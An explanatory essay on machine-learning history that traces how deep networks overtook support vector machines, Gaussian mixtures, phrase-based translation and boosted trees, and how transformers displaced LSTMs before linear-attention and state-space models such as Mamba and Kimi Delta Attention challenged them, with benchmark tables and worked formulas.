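ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly contest that ImageNet's makers ran on part of the collection from 2010. Every team could train on the same set of about 1.2 million images, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories. The teams' programs then had to classify new photographs whose labels the organisers kept hidden. Because a photograph labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, a program could make five guesses and was right if any of them matched the label. The top-5 error is the share of photographs on which all five guesses were wrong.

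| Year | Winner | Main method | Top-5 error | Use of deep networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | Support vector machine | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | Xerox | Support vector machine | 25.8% | – |
| 2012 | SuperVision | Deep network | 16.4% | 1 of 6 teams |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Deep network | 11.7% | "vast majority" of entries |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | Deep network | 6.7% | "almost all teams" |

The winning programs of 2010 and 2011 first measured features that people had designed, such as the directions of the edges in each small patch of an image. They then combined these measurements into one long list of numbers for the whole image, and support vector machines sorted the lists into categories. The 2011 winner used linear machines without a kernel, because the long list already spread the examples out in a larger space, as a kernel would.

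SuperVision consisted of Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, all at the University of Toronto. Their network, now usually called AlexNet, worked directly from the colour values of the pixels and had 60 million adjustable parameters. They trained it on graphics processors and used a new technique called dropout, which switches off units at random during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them.

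The runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo, had an error of 26.2 percent. For SuperVision, the fairer figure to compare is 16.4 percent, because the often-quoted 15.3 percent came from an entry that used extra training images. The gap of almost 10 points was about four times the improvement from 2010 to 2011. The older approach seems to have stalled, as its best result in 2012 was slightly worse than Xerox's the year before, although the organisers had changed some of the categories.

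Russakovsky and colleagues don't give exact shares for 2013 and 2014. If their "vast majority" means 85 percent, the ratio of deep networks to other methods went from 0.2 to 5.7 in a year. The Fisher-Pry formula then gives 1.3 years for deep networks to go from 10 to 90 percent, compared with 12 years for corpus-based papers at the ACL meetings of the 1990s.

However, researchers changing their minds explains only part of the rapid change in the share of entries. Twenty-four teams entered in 2013, more than in the previous three years combined, and most of them were new, with no older system to give up. The change is therefore weaker evidence of how fast established groups retrained, though Oxford and Amsterdam, which had both entered in 2012 with hand-designed features, were using deep networks a year later.

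The change also took slightly longer in object detection, a harder task in which a program has to find every object in a photograph and draw a box around each. The winning team in 2013 still relied on hand-designed colour features and used a convolutional network only to rescore the results. In 2014 deep networks won outright, and the best score rose from 22.6 to 43.9 out of 100. Extra training data explained only a few points of that increase.

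Classification soon became too easy to be a useful test. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning error rate fell to 3.57 percent in 2015, below a trained person's rate of about 5 percent. It was 2.25 percent in 2017, the year the organisers retired the classification contest.

### Speech recognition

In speech recognition, deep networks replaced Gaussian mixtures rather than a kernel method. Recognisers at the time still used the hidden Markov models described earlier, in which each state stands for part of a sound. They used a Gaussian mixture, which describes the sounds typical of a state as a sum of bell curves, to judge how well a snippet of audio fitted that state.

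A neural network can do this job instead, with one adjustment. The hidden Markov model needs the probability of the audio given the state, while a network trained to recognise states gives the probability of the state given the audio. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(audio | state) = P(state | audio) · P(audio) / P(state)

P(audio) is the same for every state, so comparing states only requires dividing the network's output for each state by how common that state is. Suppose the network gives "silence" a probability of 0.3 and a certain "t" sound 0.2, but silence makes up 30 percent of the recorded audio and the "t" only 1 percent. The adjusted scores are 1 for silence and 20 for the "t", so the "t" fits the audio much better.

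Researchers tried this around 1990 using networks with a single hidden layer between input and output. According to Hinton and colleagues, the benefits were too small to seriously challenge mixture models, and neither the hardware nor the learning algorithms of the time could handle deeper networks on large amounts of data. For most of two decades, mixture models absorbed neural networks, whose main practical use in speech recognition was to supply a few extra features to those models.

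From 2009 deep networks did well on TIMIT, a small standard test of identifying individual speech sounds. The best deep network had an error rate of 20.5 percent, slightly below the 21.7 percent of the best mixture system. The lead was often much larger on tasks with large vocabularies. The table gives the percentage of words each system got wrong, except for Bing, where it gives the percentage of whole sentences.

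| Task | Training data | Deep network | Gaussian mixture | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard phone calls, test 1 | 309 hours | 18.5 | 27.4 | 32% |
| Switchboard phone calls, test 2 | 309 hours | 16.1 | 23.6 | 32% |
| English broadcast news | 50 hours | 17.5 | 18.8 | 7% |
| Bing voice search | 24 hours | 30.4 | 36.2 | 16% |
| Google Voice Input | 5,870 hours | 12.3 | 16.0 | 23% |
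| YouTube | 1,400 hours | 47.6 | 52.3 | 9% |

Google's mixture system for Voice Input had more training data than the network, so that row understates the network's advantage. All the figures come from the groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM that built the networks. But the three companies had also spent years tuning the mixture systems and had good reason to want a strong baseline.

The best candidate for the decisive result comes from Switchboard, because rival groups had competed on this public test for years. Microsoft researchers published the first such result in 2011. With 309 hours of training data, their network did as well as a mixture system trained on 2,000 hours. To check whether depth mattered, they also tried a network with one hidden layer, which got 29.4 percent of words wrong on the first test, worse than the mixtures. Adding the neighbouring moments of sound to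 its input reduced the error to 25.7 percent. A network with seven hidden layers and roughly the same number of parameters got 19.6 percent wrong, before some final refinements.

In November 2012, Hinton and colleagues wrote that most speech recognisers still used Gaussian mixtures. Deep networks therefore took over more slowly than in image recognition, by at least some months, but the end of the transition is hard to date because companies rarely announce what is inside their recognisers. The change was also less complete, since networks replaced the Gaussian mixtures but not the hidden Markov model around them.

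### Machine translation

Before deep networks, the standard machine translation systems were phrase-based, an approach descended from IBM's statistical method. A phrase-based system splits a sentence into short phrases and looks up each one in a table of possible translations learned from translated texts. It then scores each candidate translation by how likely its phrase pairs are, how fluent it sounds and how far the phrases have moved from their original order.

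Such a formula can easily include another component, and researchers first used neural networks this way. The translation researcher Philipp Koehn, in *Statistical Machine Translation* (2017), mentions networks that scored candidate phrases or determined word order. A network added in 2014 greatly improved an already very strong system. That year, it was reasonable to expect phrase-based translation to absorb neural networks and survive.

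Other researchers tried to translate without phrase tables. In a purely neural system, one part of the network turns the source sentence into numbers, and another part uses them to produce the translation word by word. Training adjusts both parts together on sentences paired with their translations. The first attempts date from 2013, and several better-known systems followed in 2014.

Only one purely neural system entered WMT, machine translation's main contest, in 2015. *Montreal Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT'15* (Jean, Firat and colleagues, 2015), which describes that system, called neural results comparable to the state of the art on a few tasks. Koehn writes that the system was competitive but that traditional ones beat it. According to him, neural systems won for almost all language pairs in 2016, and almost all entries were neural in 2017.

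The official rankings for 2016 are less one-sided. *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016) ranks systems in 12 translation directions, such as German to English, using human comparisons, and treats systems as tied when the difference could be chance. The University of Edinburgh's neural system came first outright in four directions, all between English and either Czech or German. Neural systems tied for first in four more. Commercial online services led in both Turkish directions, and phrase-based and online systems tied for first from Finnish to English. A rule-based system won from English to Russian, about a decade after Google's statistical system had seemed to show that statistical translation was better than rule-based.

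Koehn's account fits better if one excludes commercial services and considers only systems trained on the organisers' data. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016), in *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16*, counted their systems as best or joint best of this group in seven of the eight directions they entered. In 2015, at a smaller contest on translating talks, a neural system had already beaten the phrase-based ones by a wide margin from English to German. So the decisive result came in 2015 or 2016, depending on whether one language pair is enough evidence.

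Google switched to neural translation at about the same time, introducing it for Chinese to English in September 2016 and for several more languages that November. Unusually, the product changed before most contest entries did. In the previous change, from rules to statistics, commercial translation had lagged research by many years.

### Boosted trees and tables of data

Deep networks' success with images, sound and text didn't carry over to tables. A bank's table of loans, for example, might have a row for each customer and columns for age, income, postcode and missed payments. The task is to predict another column, such as whether the customer will repay. For more than ten years after 2012, boosted decision trees were usually the best general method for this.

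A decision tree asks a series of simple questions, such as whether income is above $40,000, and makes a prediction at the end of each path. One tree is rarely accurate. Boosting builds hundreds of small trees in turn, and each new tree learns to predict the errors that remain:

Fₘ(x) = Fₘ₋₁(x) + ν · hₘ(x)

Fₘ₋₁ is the prediction from the trees so far, hₘ is the new tree, and ν is a small number that limits each tree's influence. Suppose a house sold for $400,000 and the trees so far predict $300,000. If the next tree estimates the shortfall at $100,000 and ν is 0.1, the prediction rises to $310,000, leaving a $90,000 shortfall for later trees to reduce.

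Boosted trees, like Gaussian mixtures, are not a kernel method. The papers on the three most popular programs for building them, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, date from 2016, 2017 and 2018, so boosted trees made some of their biggest advances after AlexNet. Meanwhile, researchers kept proposing new neural networks for tabular data. In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?* (2022), Grinsztajn and colleagues found that trees were still ahead on medium-sized tables.

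A different kind of network, TabPFN, changed this. It first appeared in 2022 and is a transformer trained in advance on huge numbers of artificial tables. Given a table of known cases along with new rows, it predicts the missing values without any further training. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, published in *Nature* in January 2025, Hollmann and colleagues reported that a second version beat boosted trees on tables of up to 10,000 rows. That is the most plausible decisive result, although it covered only small tables.

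The public leaderboard TabArena has tracked the contest since then. Its maintainers chose 51 datasets from 1,053 candidates, according to *TabPFN-3* (2026), and the methods they compare include the three tree-building programs. *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces the November 2026 version, which ranks 99 methods. Kumo-Tabular, a pretrained network from NVIDIA, is in first place. With its default settings, it won about 95 percent of its pairwise comparisons with other methods, though its average rank of 6.2 means it wasn't best on every dataset.

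It is too early to conclude that networks have replaced trees. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) notes that TabArena's tasks assume that all the rows come from the same distribution, so a lead on TabArena doesn't show which method copes better when, for example, a bank's new customers differ from its past ones. The datasets also stop at 100,000 rows, and many companies have far more. *FTFM* (2026) attributes some of the leading networks' advantage to averaging many predictions, and found that one gap between two networks was no longer statistically significant when each made a single prediction. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) also points out that CatBoost remains a strong choice for anyone who doesn't want to tune settings.

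### Takeover times by field

The table uses the same definitions as the one for statistical methods. For each field, incubation starts with the first published attempt to use the type of method that eventually won.

| Field | Incumbent | First publication | Decisive result | Most entries or top systems | Incubation | Takeover time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | Support vector machines | 1989 | 2012 | 2013 | 23 years | 1 year |
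| Speech recognition | Gaussian mixtures | About 1990 | 2011 | After 2012 | About 21 years | More than 1 year |
| Translation | Phrase-based systems | 2013 | 2016 | 2017 | 3 years | 1 year |
| Tables of data | Boosted trees | 2022 | 2025 | 2026, on benchmarks | 3 years | About 1 year |

The short incubation times in the last two rows depend heavily on what counts as the same method. Counted from the 1986 backpropagation papers, incubation took 30 years for translation and 39 for tabular data. The takeover times depend less on such choices. They are shorter than those for statistical methods partly because they come from contests and leaderboards rather than counts of papers.

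The fields also changed at different times. The second version of TabPFN came thirteen years after AlexNet, and for most of that time, a forecaster who expected the ImageNet result to be repeated within a year or two would have been roughly right about translation but wrong about tabular data.

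## How long did transformers take to replace recurrent networks?

Machine translation researchers switched from recurrent networks to transformers in about a year. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in June 2017, and in the main translation contest of 2018, 29 systems were transformers while only four used the basic recurrent design. Google's translation service switched more slowly. In 2020 it used a transformer to encode the source text but still used a recurrent network to generate the translation.

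### Recurrent networks with gated memory

A recurrent network's memory is a list of numbers, which it updates after each word. Simple recurrent networks are hard to train on long texts because training traces each error back through the steps that contributed to it, and each step multiplies the error signal by some factor. If the factor is 0.9, about half a percent of the signal is left after 50 steps, so the network learns almost nothing from words that far back.

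In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a design that largely fixes this, the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. In the version that became standard, each memory cell follows two equations:

cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · gₜ

hₜ = oₜ · tanh(cₜ)

Here cₜ is the cell's content after word t, gₜ is the new information, and hₜ is the cell's output. The other three symbols are gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the network calculates from the current word and the previous outputs. The forget gate f controls how much old content stays, the input gate i controls how much new information enters, and the output gate o controls how much of its content the cell outputs.

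To predict "are" in the sentence "The keys that my brother left on the kitchen table are missing", the network has to retain the information that "keys" is plural. One cell might store a 1 at "keys". If its forget gate then stays at 0.99 and its input gate near 0 for the next eight words, the cell still holds 0.92 when the network predicts the verb.

The drawback is speed. The gates at each word depend on the outputs from the word before, so the network can't start on the hundredth word until it has finished the first 99. This holds even in training, when the whole text is available from the start. A graphics processor can do thousands of calculations at once, but a recurrent network can use that power only within a single step or by processing many texts in parallel. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) points out that memory limits how many long texts can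 be processed at once.

### Attention before the transformer

The first well-known neural translators had two recurrent parts, an encoder that read the source sentence and a decoder that wrote the translation. The encoder passed on a list of numbers that was the same length whether the sentence had five words or fifty. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that this fixed length was a bottleneck, and let the decoder look back at the whole source sentence.

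Before producing each word, their decoder gives every source position a weight. The weights add up to 1, and the decoder uses them to average the encoder's outputs at those positions. When it translates "The black cat sleeps" into French, most of the weight for "chat" might fall on "cat". The network learns to assign the weights during training, without labels showing which words correspond. The system translated English into French about as well as the best phrase-based system of the time.

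Recurrent networks with attention then became the standard in translation research, and companies such as Baidu and Google soon adopted recurrent translators in large products.

### What the transformer removed

Vaswani and colleagues, most of them at Google, removed the recurrence but kept the encoder, the decoder and the attention between them. In place of recurrence, each position in the encoder and decoder collects information directly from other positions in the same text, which is called self-attention.

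For every position, the network calculates a query, a key and a value, each of them a list of numbers. The query represents what information would be useful at that position, the key is what other positions' queries match against, and the value is the information itself. The formula is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) · V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values for all positions, and dₖ is the dimension of each key. The product QKᵀ gives a score for every pair of positions. Softmax turns each position's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Dividing the scores by √dₖ keeps them from growing so large that one weight is nearly 1 and the rest are nearly 0, which would slow learning.

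In the sentence "The cup fell off the table and it broke", the query for "it" might score 6 against the key for "cup" and 2 against the key for "table". If dₖ is 4, dividing by √4 gives 3 and 1. Leaving out the other words, softmax turns these into weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the network's new description of "it" comes mostly from "cup".

None of this requires waiting for the previous word, so in training the network processes all positions at once. The decoder blocks out later positions so that it cannot copy the words it is supposed to predict. Self-attention does not account for word order, so the network adds a pattern of numbers to each word that encodes its position.

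Self-attention compares all pairs of positions, which takes work proportional to n² · d, where n is the number of positions and d is the length of the list of numbers that describes each one. A recurrent layer takes work proportional to n · d². In the smaller of the two transformers in the paper, d is 512, so self-attention takes about a tenth as much work as a recurrent layer on a 50-word sentence. The recurrent layer takes less work only beyond 512 words.

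The usual measure of translation quality was BLEU, which gives a score from 0 to 100 based on how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one. The table shows BLEU scores for translation from English and the estimated number of arithmetic operations used in training. An ensemble combines several trained networks.

| System | German, BLEU | French, BLEU | German, operations | French, operations |
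|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent system of 2016 | 24.6 | 39.9 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| The same, ensemble | 26.3 | 41.2 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| ConvS2S, convolutional | 25.2 | 40.5 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| The same, ensemble | 26.4 | 41.3 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, small | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, large | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

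On the German translation test, the small transformer beat every earlier system, including the ensembles, after 12 hours of training on eight graphics processors. On the French test, it did worse than the earlier systems. The large transformer beat the best French ensemble by only half a point, but it used about a fiftieth of the computation.

Facebook's convolutional model, ConvS2S, came out only weeks before the transformer, and it too beat Google's recurrent system. Someone who favored ConvS2S in May 2017 would have correctly predicted the decline of recurrent networks but not that transformers would replace them.

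### The translation contests of 2017 to 2019

The transformer came too late for WMT 2017, because teams had already submitted their translations in May. Edinburgh, the most successful research team of 2016, again entered recurrent networks with attention, this time in 12 translation directions (Sennrich, Birch and colleagues, 2017, *The University of Edinburgh's Neural MT Systems for WMT17*). Systran, whose rule-based software Google had once used, entered a purely neural system made of LSTMs with attention (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2017, *SYSTRAN Purely Neural MT Engines for WMT2017*).

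Most teams had switched to transformers by 2018. Bojar, Federmann and colleagues (2018), in *Findings of the 2018 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT18)*, counted 29 systems based on the transformer, four on the basic recurrent design with attention, three phrase-based systems and two rule-based ones. Transformers made up 76 percent of the total, up from none a year earlier. The count simplifies somewhat, since several teams combined different types of network. Edinburgh used two transformers and two recurrent networks for Estonian and Finnish, and only recurrent networks for its other languages. Cambridge combined transformers with a recurrent, a convolutional and a phrase-based system, and the organisers guessed that the transformers dominated the output.

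In 2019, more than 80 percent of the entries that contestants described in a poll included a transformer. A few teams still entered recurrent networks, some of them for Kazakh, which has little training data.

Recurrent networks were also still improving. Bapna, Foster and colleagues (2018), mostly at Google, noticed in *The Best of Both Worlds* that each new architecture had arrived with its own training techniques, most of which would also work on older architectures. When they gave a recurrent network the newer techniques, it beat both the convolutional network and the transformer on the German and French tests. Hybrids of the recurrent network and the transformer did better still. So part of the transformer's early lead came from better training methods, and a well-tuned recurrent network could make up the rest at the scale of these tests, but the field still switched to transformers.

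*Recent Advances in Google Translate* (Caswell and Liang, 2020) announced that Google had replaced its 2016 system with a hybrid of a transformer encoder and a recurrent decoder. Google's tests had suggested that most of the transformer's gain in quality came from the encoder, and that the transformer decoder was not significantly better than the recurrent one. The recurrent decoder was also much faster in use. Either decoder has to produce one word at a time, so the transformer can't benefit from parallel processing. It must also look back over all the words so far, while a recurrent decoder only updates a memory of fixed size.

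Google's new translation service scored an average of 5 BLEU points higher than the old one across more than 100 languages, about as much as Google had gained by moving from phrase-based to neural translation. But Google had also cleaned its training data, added artificial examples and trained many languages together, so the transformer accounts for only part of the gain.

### GPT, BERT and speech recognition

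Outside translation, the transformer spread through pretraining, in which a network first learns from large amounts of ordinary text and then adapts to a particular task. Pretraining also worked with recurrent networks, such as the LSTMs in ELMo, a well-known model from early 2018. Two transformers followed that year, OpenAI's GPT in June and Google's BERT in October.

GLUE, a set of nine tests of language understanding released that spring, allowed a direct comparison. On eight of the tests (the ninth had known faults), a system built on ELMo averaged 71.0, GPT 75.1 and the larger version of BERT 82.1. In mid-2019, about a year after GPT, transformers led the leaderboard, and a newer one scored 88.4 on all nine tests, above the human baseline of 87.1.

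These scores don't isolate the effect of the architecture, because the systems also differed in size, training data and the way they used the text on each side of a word. OpenAI ran a more controlled test by replacing the transformer in its GPT setup with an LSTM. The average score fell by 5.6 points, which suggests that the architecture mattered a good deal, although the LSTM had only one layer and the transformer had twelve.

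Speech recognition changed slightly later. In a 2019 comparison on 15 speech recognition tests, transformers beat recurrent networks on 13. In 2020 Google researchers introduced the Conformer, which adds convolution to a transformer to better capture local patterns of sound, and it soon became a standard design. The recogniser that Google put on its phones in 2019 was still recurrent. A phone has to show words while the user is still talking, which suits a recurrent network, because it processes sound in order, better than a transformer, which normally compares all parts of a recording.

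The table uses the earlier definitions of incubation and takeover time.

| Field | First publication | Decisive result | Most entries or top systems | Incubation | Takeover time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation contests | 2017 | 2017 | 2018 | Under 1 year | 1 year |
| Language-understanding tests | 2018 | 2018 | 2019 | Under 1 year | About 1 year |
| Speech recognition | 2018 | 2019 | After 2020 | About 1 year | More than 1 year |
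| Google Translate | 2017 | 2017 | 2020, encoder only | Under 1 year | 3 years |

The incubation period was close to zero because the paper that introduced the transformer also contained the decisive result. The period is three years if counted from the 2014 attention paper, and the transformer also relied on decades of work on training deep networks. The takeover looks slower in the literature as a whole. By 2022, transformers had reached only 47 percent in the count of computational-linguistics preprints described earlier.

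### How large the advantage was

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) compared LSTMs and transformers trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in passages of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted early tokens as well as the transformers did, but fell behind on later ones. An LSTM has to compress everything it has processed into a fixed-size memory, while a transformer can use any earlier token in the passage directly.

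Short sentences probably help explain why recurrent networks could still compete in translation. The English sentences in the 2018 contest averaged about 20 words, so translating them one at a time made little use of the transformer's main strength.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and compared how much computation each type needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much as the transformer at a fairly easy target and 29 times as much at a harder one. For the computing budgets of 2017, they estimated that a transformer could match an LSTM's performance with about 1/77 of the computation.

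The gain grows because the two curves have different slopes. Above some floor that no model can get below, suppose that the old method's loss falls in proportion to C⁻ᵃ and the new method's in proportion to C⁻ᵇ, with b larger than a. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of computation gives

f(C) ∝ C^(1 − a/b)

In an invented example where a = 0.06 and b = 0.08, f grows as C^0.25. Suppose that on a small budget, the new method needs half the computation to match the old one. Using the whole budget on the new method then lowers the loss above the floor by only about 5 percent. With 10,000 times the budget, the new method needs a twentieth of the computation to match the old one, and using the whole budget lowers that loss by 21 percent. With a sixteenth of the original budget, the two methods perform equally well, and with less than that the new method is worse.

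Researchers can pick the wrong design if they rely on small tests. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods do worse than the incumbent at small scale but better at large scale. Nobody would discover this without spending heavily on a method that looks worse in small tests. The transformer didn't have this problem, since it was already ahead in translation at budgets many laboratories could afford.

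Most other improvements they tested did not change the slope. They built a "retro" transformer without four of the main refinements made since 2017, and its loss fell at almost the same rate as a modern one's. All the refinements they tested, including a better training procedure, were together worth less than a factor of 10. Extrapolating to 2023 budgets, they estimate that the move from LSTMs to an early transformer was worth a factor of 352.

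That last figure is uncertain. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading model in 2023, so a small error in either slope would change the result greatly. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale up transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. On the other hand, the figure is based only on the number of operations, which leaves out the LSTM's inability to do them in parallel. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that transformers also improved faster with scale than LSTMs on speech, which supports the difference in slope.

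Estimates based on published models vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted a formula to the results of 103 transformers and 127 other models, and put the transformer's gain at about 7 times, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress in algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a figure of 60 times to the same work, so even this estimate isn't settled. Averaging over models of very different sizes could also hide a gain that depends on size.

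These comparisons cover LSTM designs that predate the transformer. Newer recurrent designs, such as the one in *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), are more competitive, especially on long texts.

### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

Convolutional networks were the standard in vision, and they already processed all parts of an image in parallel. Switching to transformers therefore didn't remove a training bottleneck the way it had for text.

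In October 2020, Google researchers introduced the Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and treats them like words in a sentence. An image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels each. Unlike a convolutional network, the Vision Transformer has almost no built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together or that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears, so it has to learn this from examples.

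When trained only on ImageNet, the Vision Transformer did slightly worse than convolutional networks of similar size. After pretraining on about 300 million of Google's own images, it labelled 88.55 percent of ImageNet test images correctly with a single guess. A leading convolutional network pretrained on the same images got 87.54 percent and took about four times as much computation to train. Noisy Student, another convolutional network, was about as accurate as the transformer, so the transformer's main advantage was that it took less computation to train.

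Researchers responded to vision transformers by improving convolutional networks, much as they had improved recurrent networks for translation, but with more lasting success. In January 2022, researchers at Facebook and Berkeley started with ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network from 2015, and raised its ImageNet accuracy from 76.1 to 78.8 percent by changing only how they trained it. They then adopted design choices from transformers one at a time, without adding attention, to produce ConvNeXt. It reached about 82 percent, compared with 81.3 percent for Swin, a leading vision transformer of similar size.

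This left open whether transformers would pull ahead at larger scale, as they had with text. Google DeepMind tested that in 2023 by pretraining convolutional networks on about four billion labelled images. The best one reached 90.4 percent on ImageNet, roughly the same as vision transformers trained with similar amounts of compute. The transformer results came from earlier papers rather than a new side-by-side test, but the comparison shows no sign of a widening gap like the one between transformers and LSTMs.

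In 2026 vision transformers are the usual choice for large general-purpose image models, including the parts of LLMs that process pictures. One reason is that the same architecture handles text and images, so researchers can reuse software. Convolutional networks remain common in cameras, phones and medical imaging, where images are often plentiful but labels or computing power are scarce. Some developers use both. The main model in Meta's 2025 DINOv3 release was a vision transformer with about seven billion parameters, but Meta also trained small convolutional networks, called ConvNeXt, to imitate it on weaker hardware.

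Whether transformers have displaced convolutional networks in vision depends on the measure. Transformers have probably replaced them in the largest models, but no result in vision was as decisive as the ones in translation, and convolutional networks remain in use partly because researchers built transformer design choices into them.

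## What has become of the transformer's challengers since 2020?

No challenger had replaced the transformer outright by December 2026. But linear attention and state-space models, which both have a fixed-size memory, now make up most of the layers in several leading open models. Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in July 2026, was the largest open-weight model up to that point, and 69 of its 93 layers used linear attention. The other 24 used full attention, in which each position can draw on all the preceding text.

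### The cost of attention

Most challengers try to reduce the computation and memory that full attention needs for long texts. The computation grows with the square of the text's length, so a passage of 1,000 tokens needs about half a million comparisons, and one of a million tokens needs about half a trillion. While generating text, a transformer LLM also keeps the keys and values of every earlier token in memory and rereads them all for each new token.

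In 2020, GPT-3 could handle 2,048 tokens at a time. Gwern, an essayist who keeps a bibliography of attempts to remove attention's quadratic cost, considered this one of the model's most frustrating limits. The problem has since become more pressing, because an LLM that spends hours on a software project can process hundreds of thousands of tokens.

### Linear attention

Angelos Katharopoulos and colleagues proposed linear attention in 2020. They removed the softmax, the step that turns scores into weights, which lets the computer multiply the matrices in a different order:

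(QKᵀ)V = Q(KᵀV)

The left side builds a table of scores for every pair of positions. The right side never does, and KᵀV is the same size however long the text is. When the model reads one token at a time, this becomes a recurrence:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

oₜ = Sₜᵀqₜ

The matrix S is the memory. Each token adds its value v to S under its key k, and the query q reads from S to produce the output o. The claim was that this would do what attention does with a constant amount of computation per token.

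Stored items interfere with one another when their keys overlap. Suppose a key is a pair of numbers and a value is a single number. After storing 5 under the key (1, 0) and 2 under (0, 1), the memory is (5, 2), and the query (1, 0) correctly returns 5. Storing 10 under a third key, (0.6, 0.8), changes the memory to (11, 10), and the query (1, 0) now returns 11. The third key overlaps with the first two, and a memory of two numbers has room for only two keys that don't overlap.

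Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, describe two main repairs. A forget gate multiplies the old memory by a number below 1 before each addition, so that old items fade. The delta rule instead looks up what the memory already returns for the new key and stores only the correction:

Sₜ = (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ

In the example, the memory returns 4.6 for the third key before anything is stored there, so with β = 1 the correction is 5.4. The memory then returns exactly 10 for the third key and 8.24 for the query (1, 0), which is still wrong but closer to the correct value, 5. Gated DeltaNet combines the delta rule with a forget gate. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), Moonshot's version, lets each channel of the memory forget at its own rate.

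These designs resemble the LSTM, but their gates depend on the incoming tokens and not on the previous output. The memory changes by plain multiplication and addition, so a chip can compute many steps in parallel during training.

KDA saves a lot of memory on long inputs. Each KDA head in Kimi K3 has a memory of 128 by 128 numbers, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. An ordinary attention head of the same width stores 256 numbers per token, so it uses as much memory after 64 tokens. At K3's limit of a million tokens, it would need more than 15,000 times as much as the KDA head.

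### State-space models

State-space models arrived at nearly the same place from control engineering, where a few hidden variables summarise everything that has happened to a system. Albert Gu and colleagues introduced S4, the first influential version for long sequences, in 2021. Its recurrence is

hₜ = Āhₜ₋₁ + B̄xₜ

yₜ = Chₜ

with Ā = exp(ΔA). Here x is the input, h is the hidden state, y is the output, and Δ is the length of a time step. S4 uses the same matrices at every step, so it gives a filler word as much room in memory as a name.

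Mamba, which Gu and Tri Dao released in December 2023, lets Δ, B and C depend on the current token. For example, if the state is a single number and A = −1, a network that sets Δ to 0.01 for "the" keeps 99 percent of the state and adds almost nothing new. If it sets Δ to 2 for a surname, it keeps 14 percent, and the new state mostly records the surname.

Gu and Dao reported that a Mamba model with about 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size. But *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) points out that Gu and Dao trained Mamba's language models on passages of at most 2,000 tokens and showed its long-context ability only on synthetic tasks. Pure Mamba models later grew to about 8 billion parameters but no larger. In Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, Nathan Lambert, who works on language models at the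 research institute Ai2, recalls that the early alternatives to attention faded because they were awkward to implement and train and did worse when scaled up.

Mamba-3, a state-space model, appeared in 2026. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) analyses it and also rewrites KDA, a form of linear attention, as a state-space model in which each component of the memory decays at its own rate. So linear attention and state-space models, which began as separate challengers, are now close to being one family.

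### RWKV, xLSTM and Titans

Other researchers set out to modernise the recurrent network. RWKV, a community project whose main paper appeared in 2023, was designed to train like a transformer and run like a recurrent network, and its largest model trained from scratch had 14 billion parameters. Sepp Hochreiter, one of the LSTM's inventors, and his colleagues presented xLSTM in 2024. One of its two variants replaces the single number in each LSTM cell with a matrix and drops the dependence on the previous output, which makes parallel training possible. The largest xLSTM has 7 billion parameters. Both architectures performed respectably against transformers of their own size, but neither has been tested at the scale of a leading LLM.

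Titans, which Google researchers introduced at the end of 2024, has a memory that learns while the model is in use. The delta rule already does this in a small way. If the error on a new item is

L = ½ ‖Sᵀk − v‖²

then one step of gradient descent, S − β∇L, works out to exactly the delta rule. Titans replaces the matrix S with a small neural network of several layers and keeps adjusting its weights as text comes in, with larger changes for more surprising tokens.

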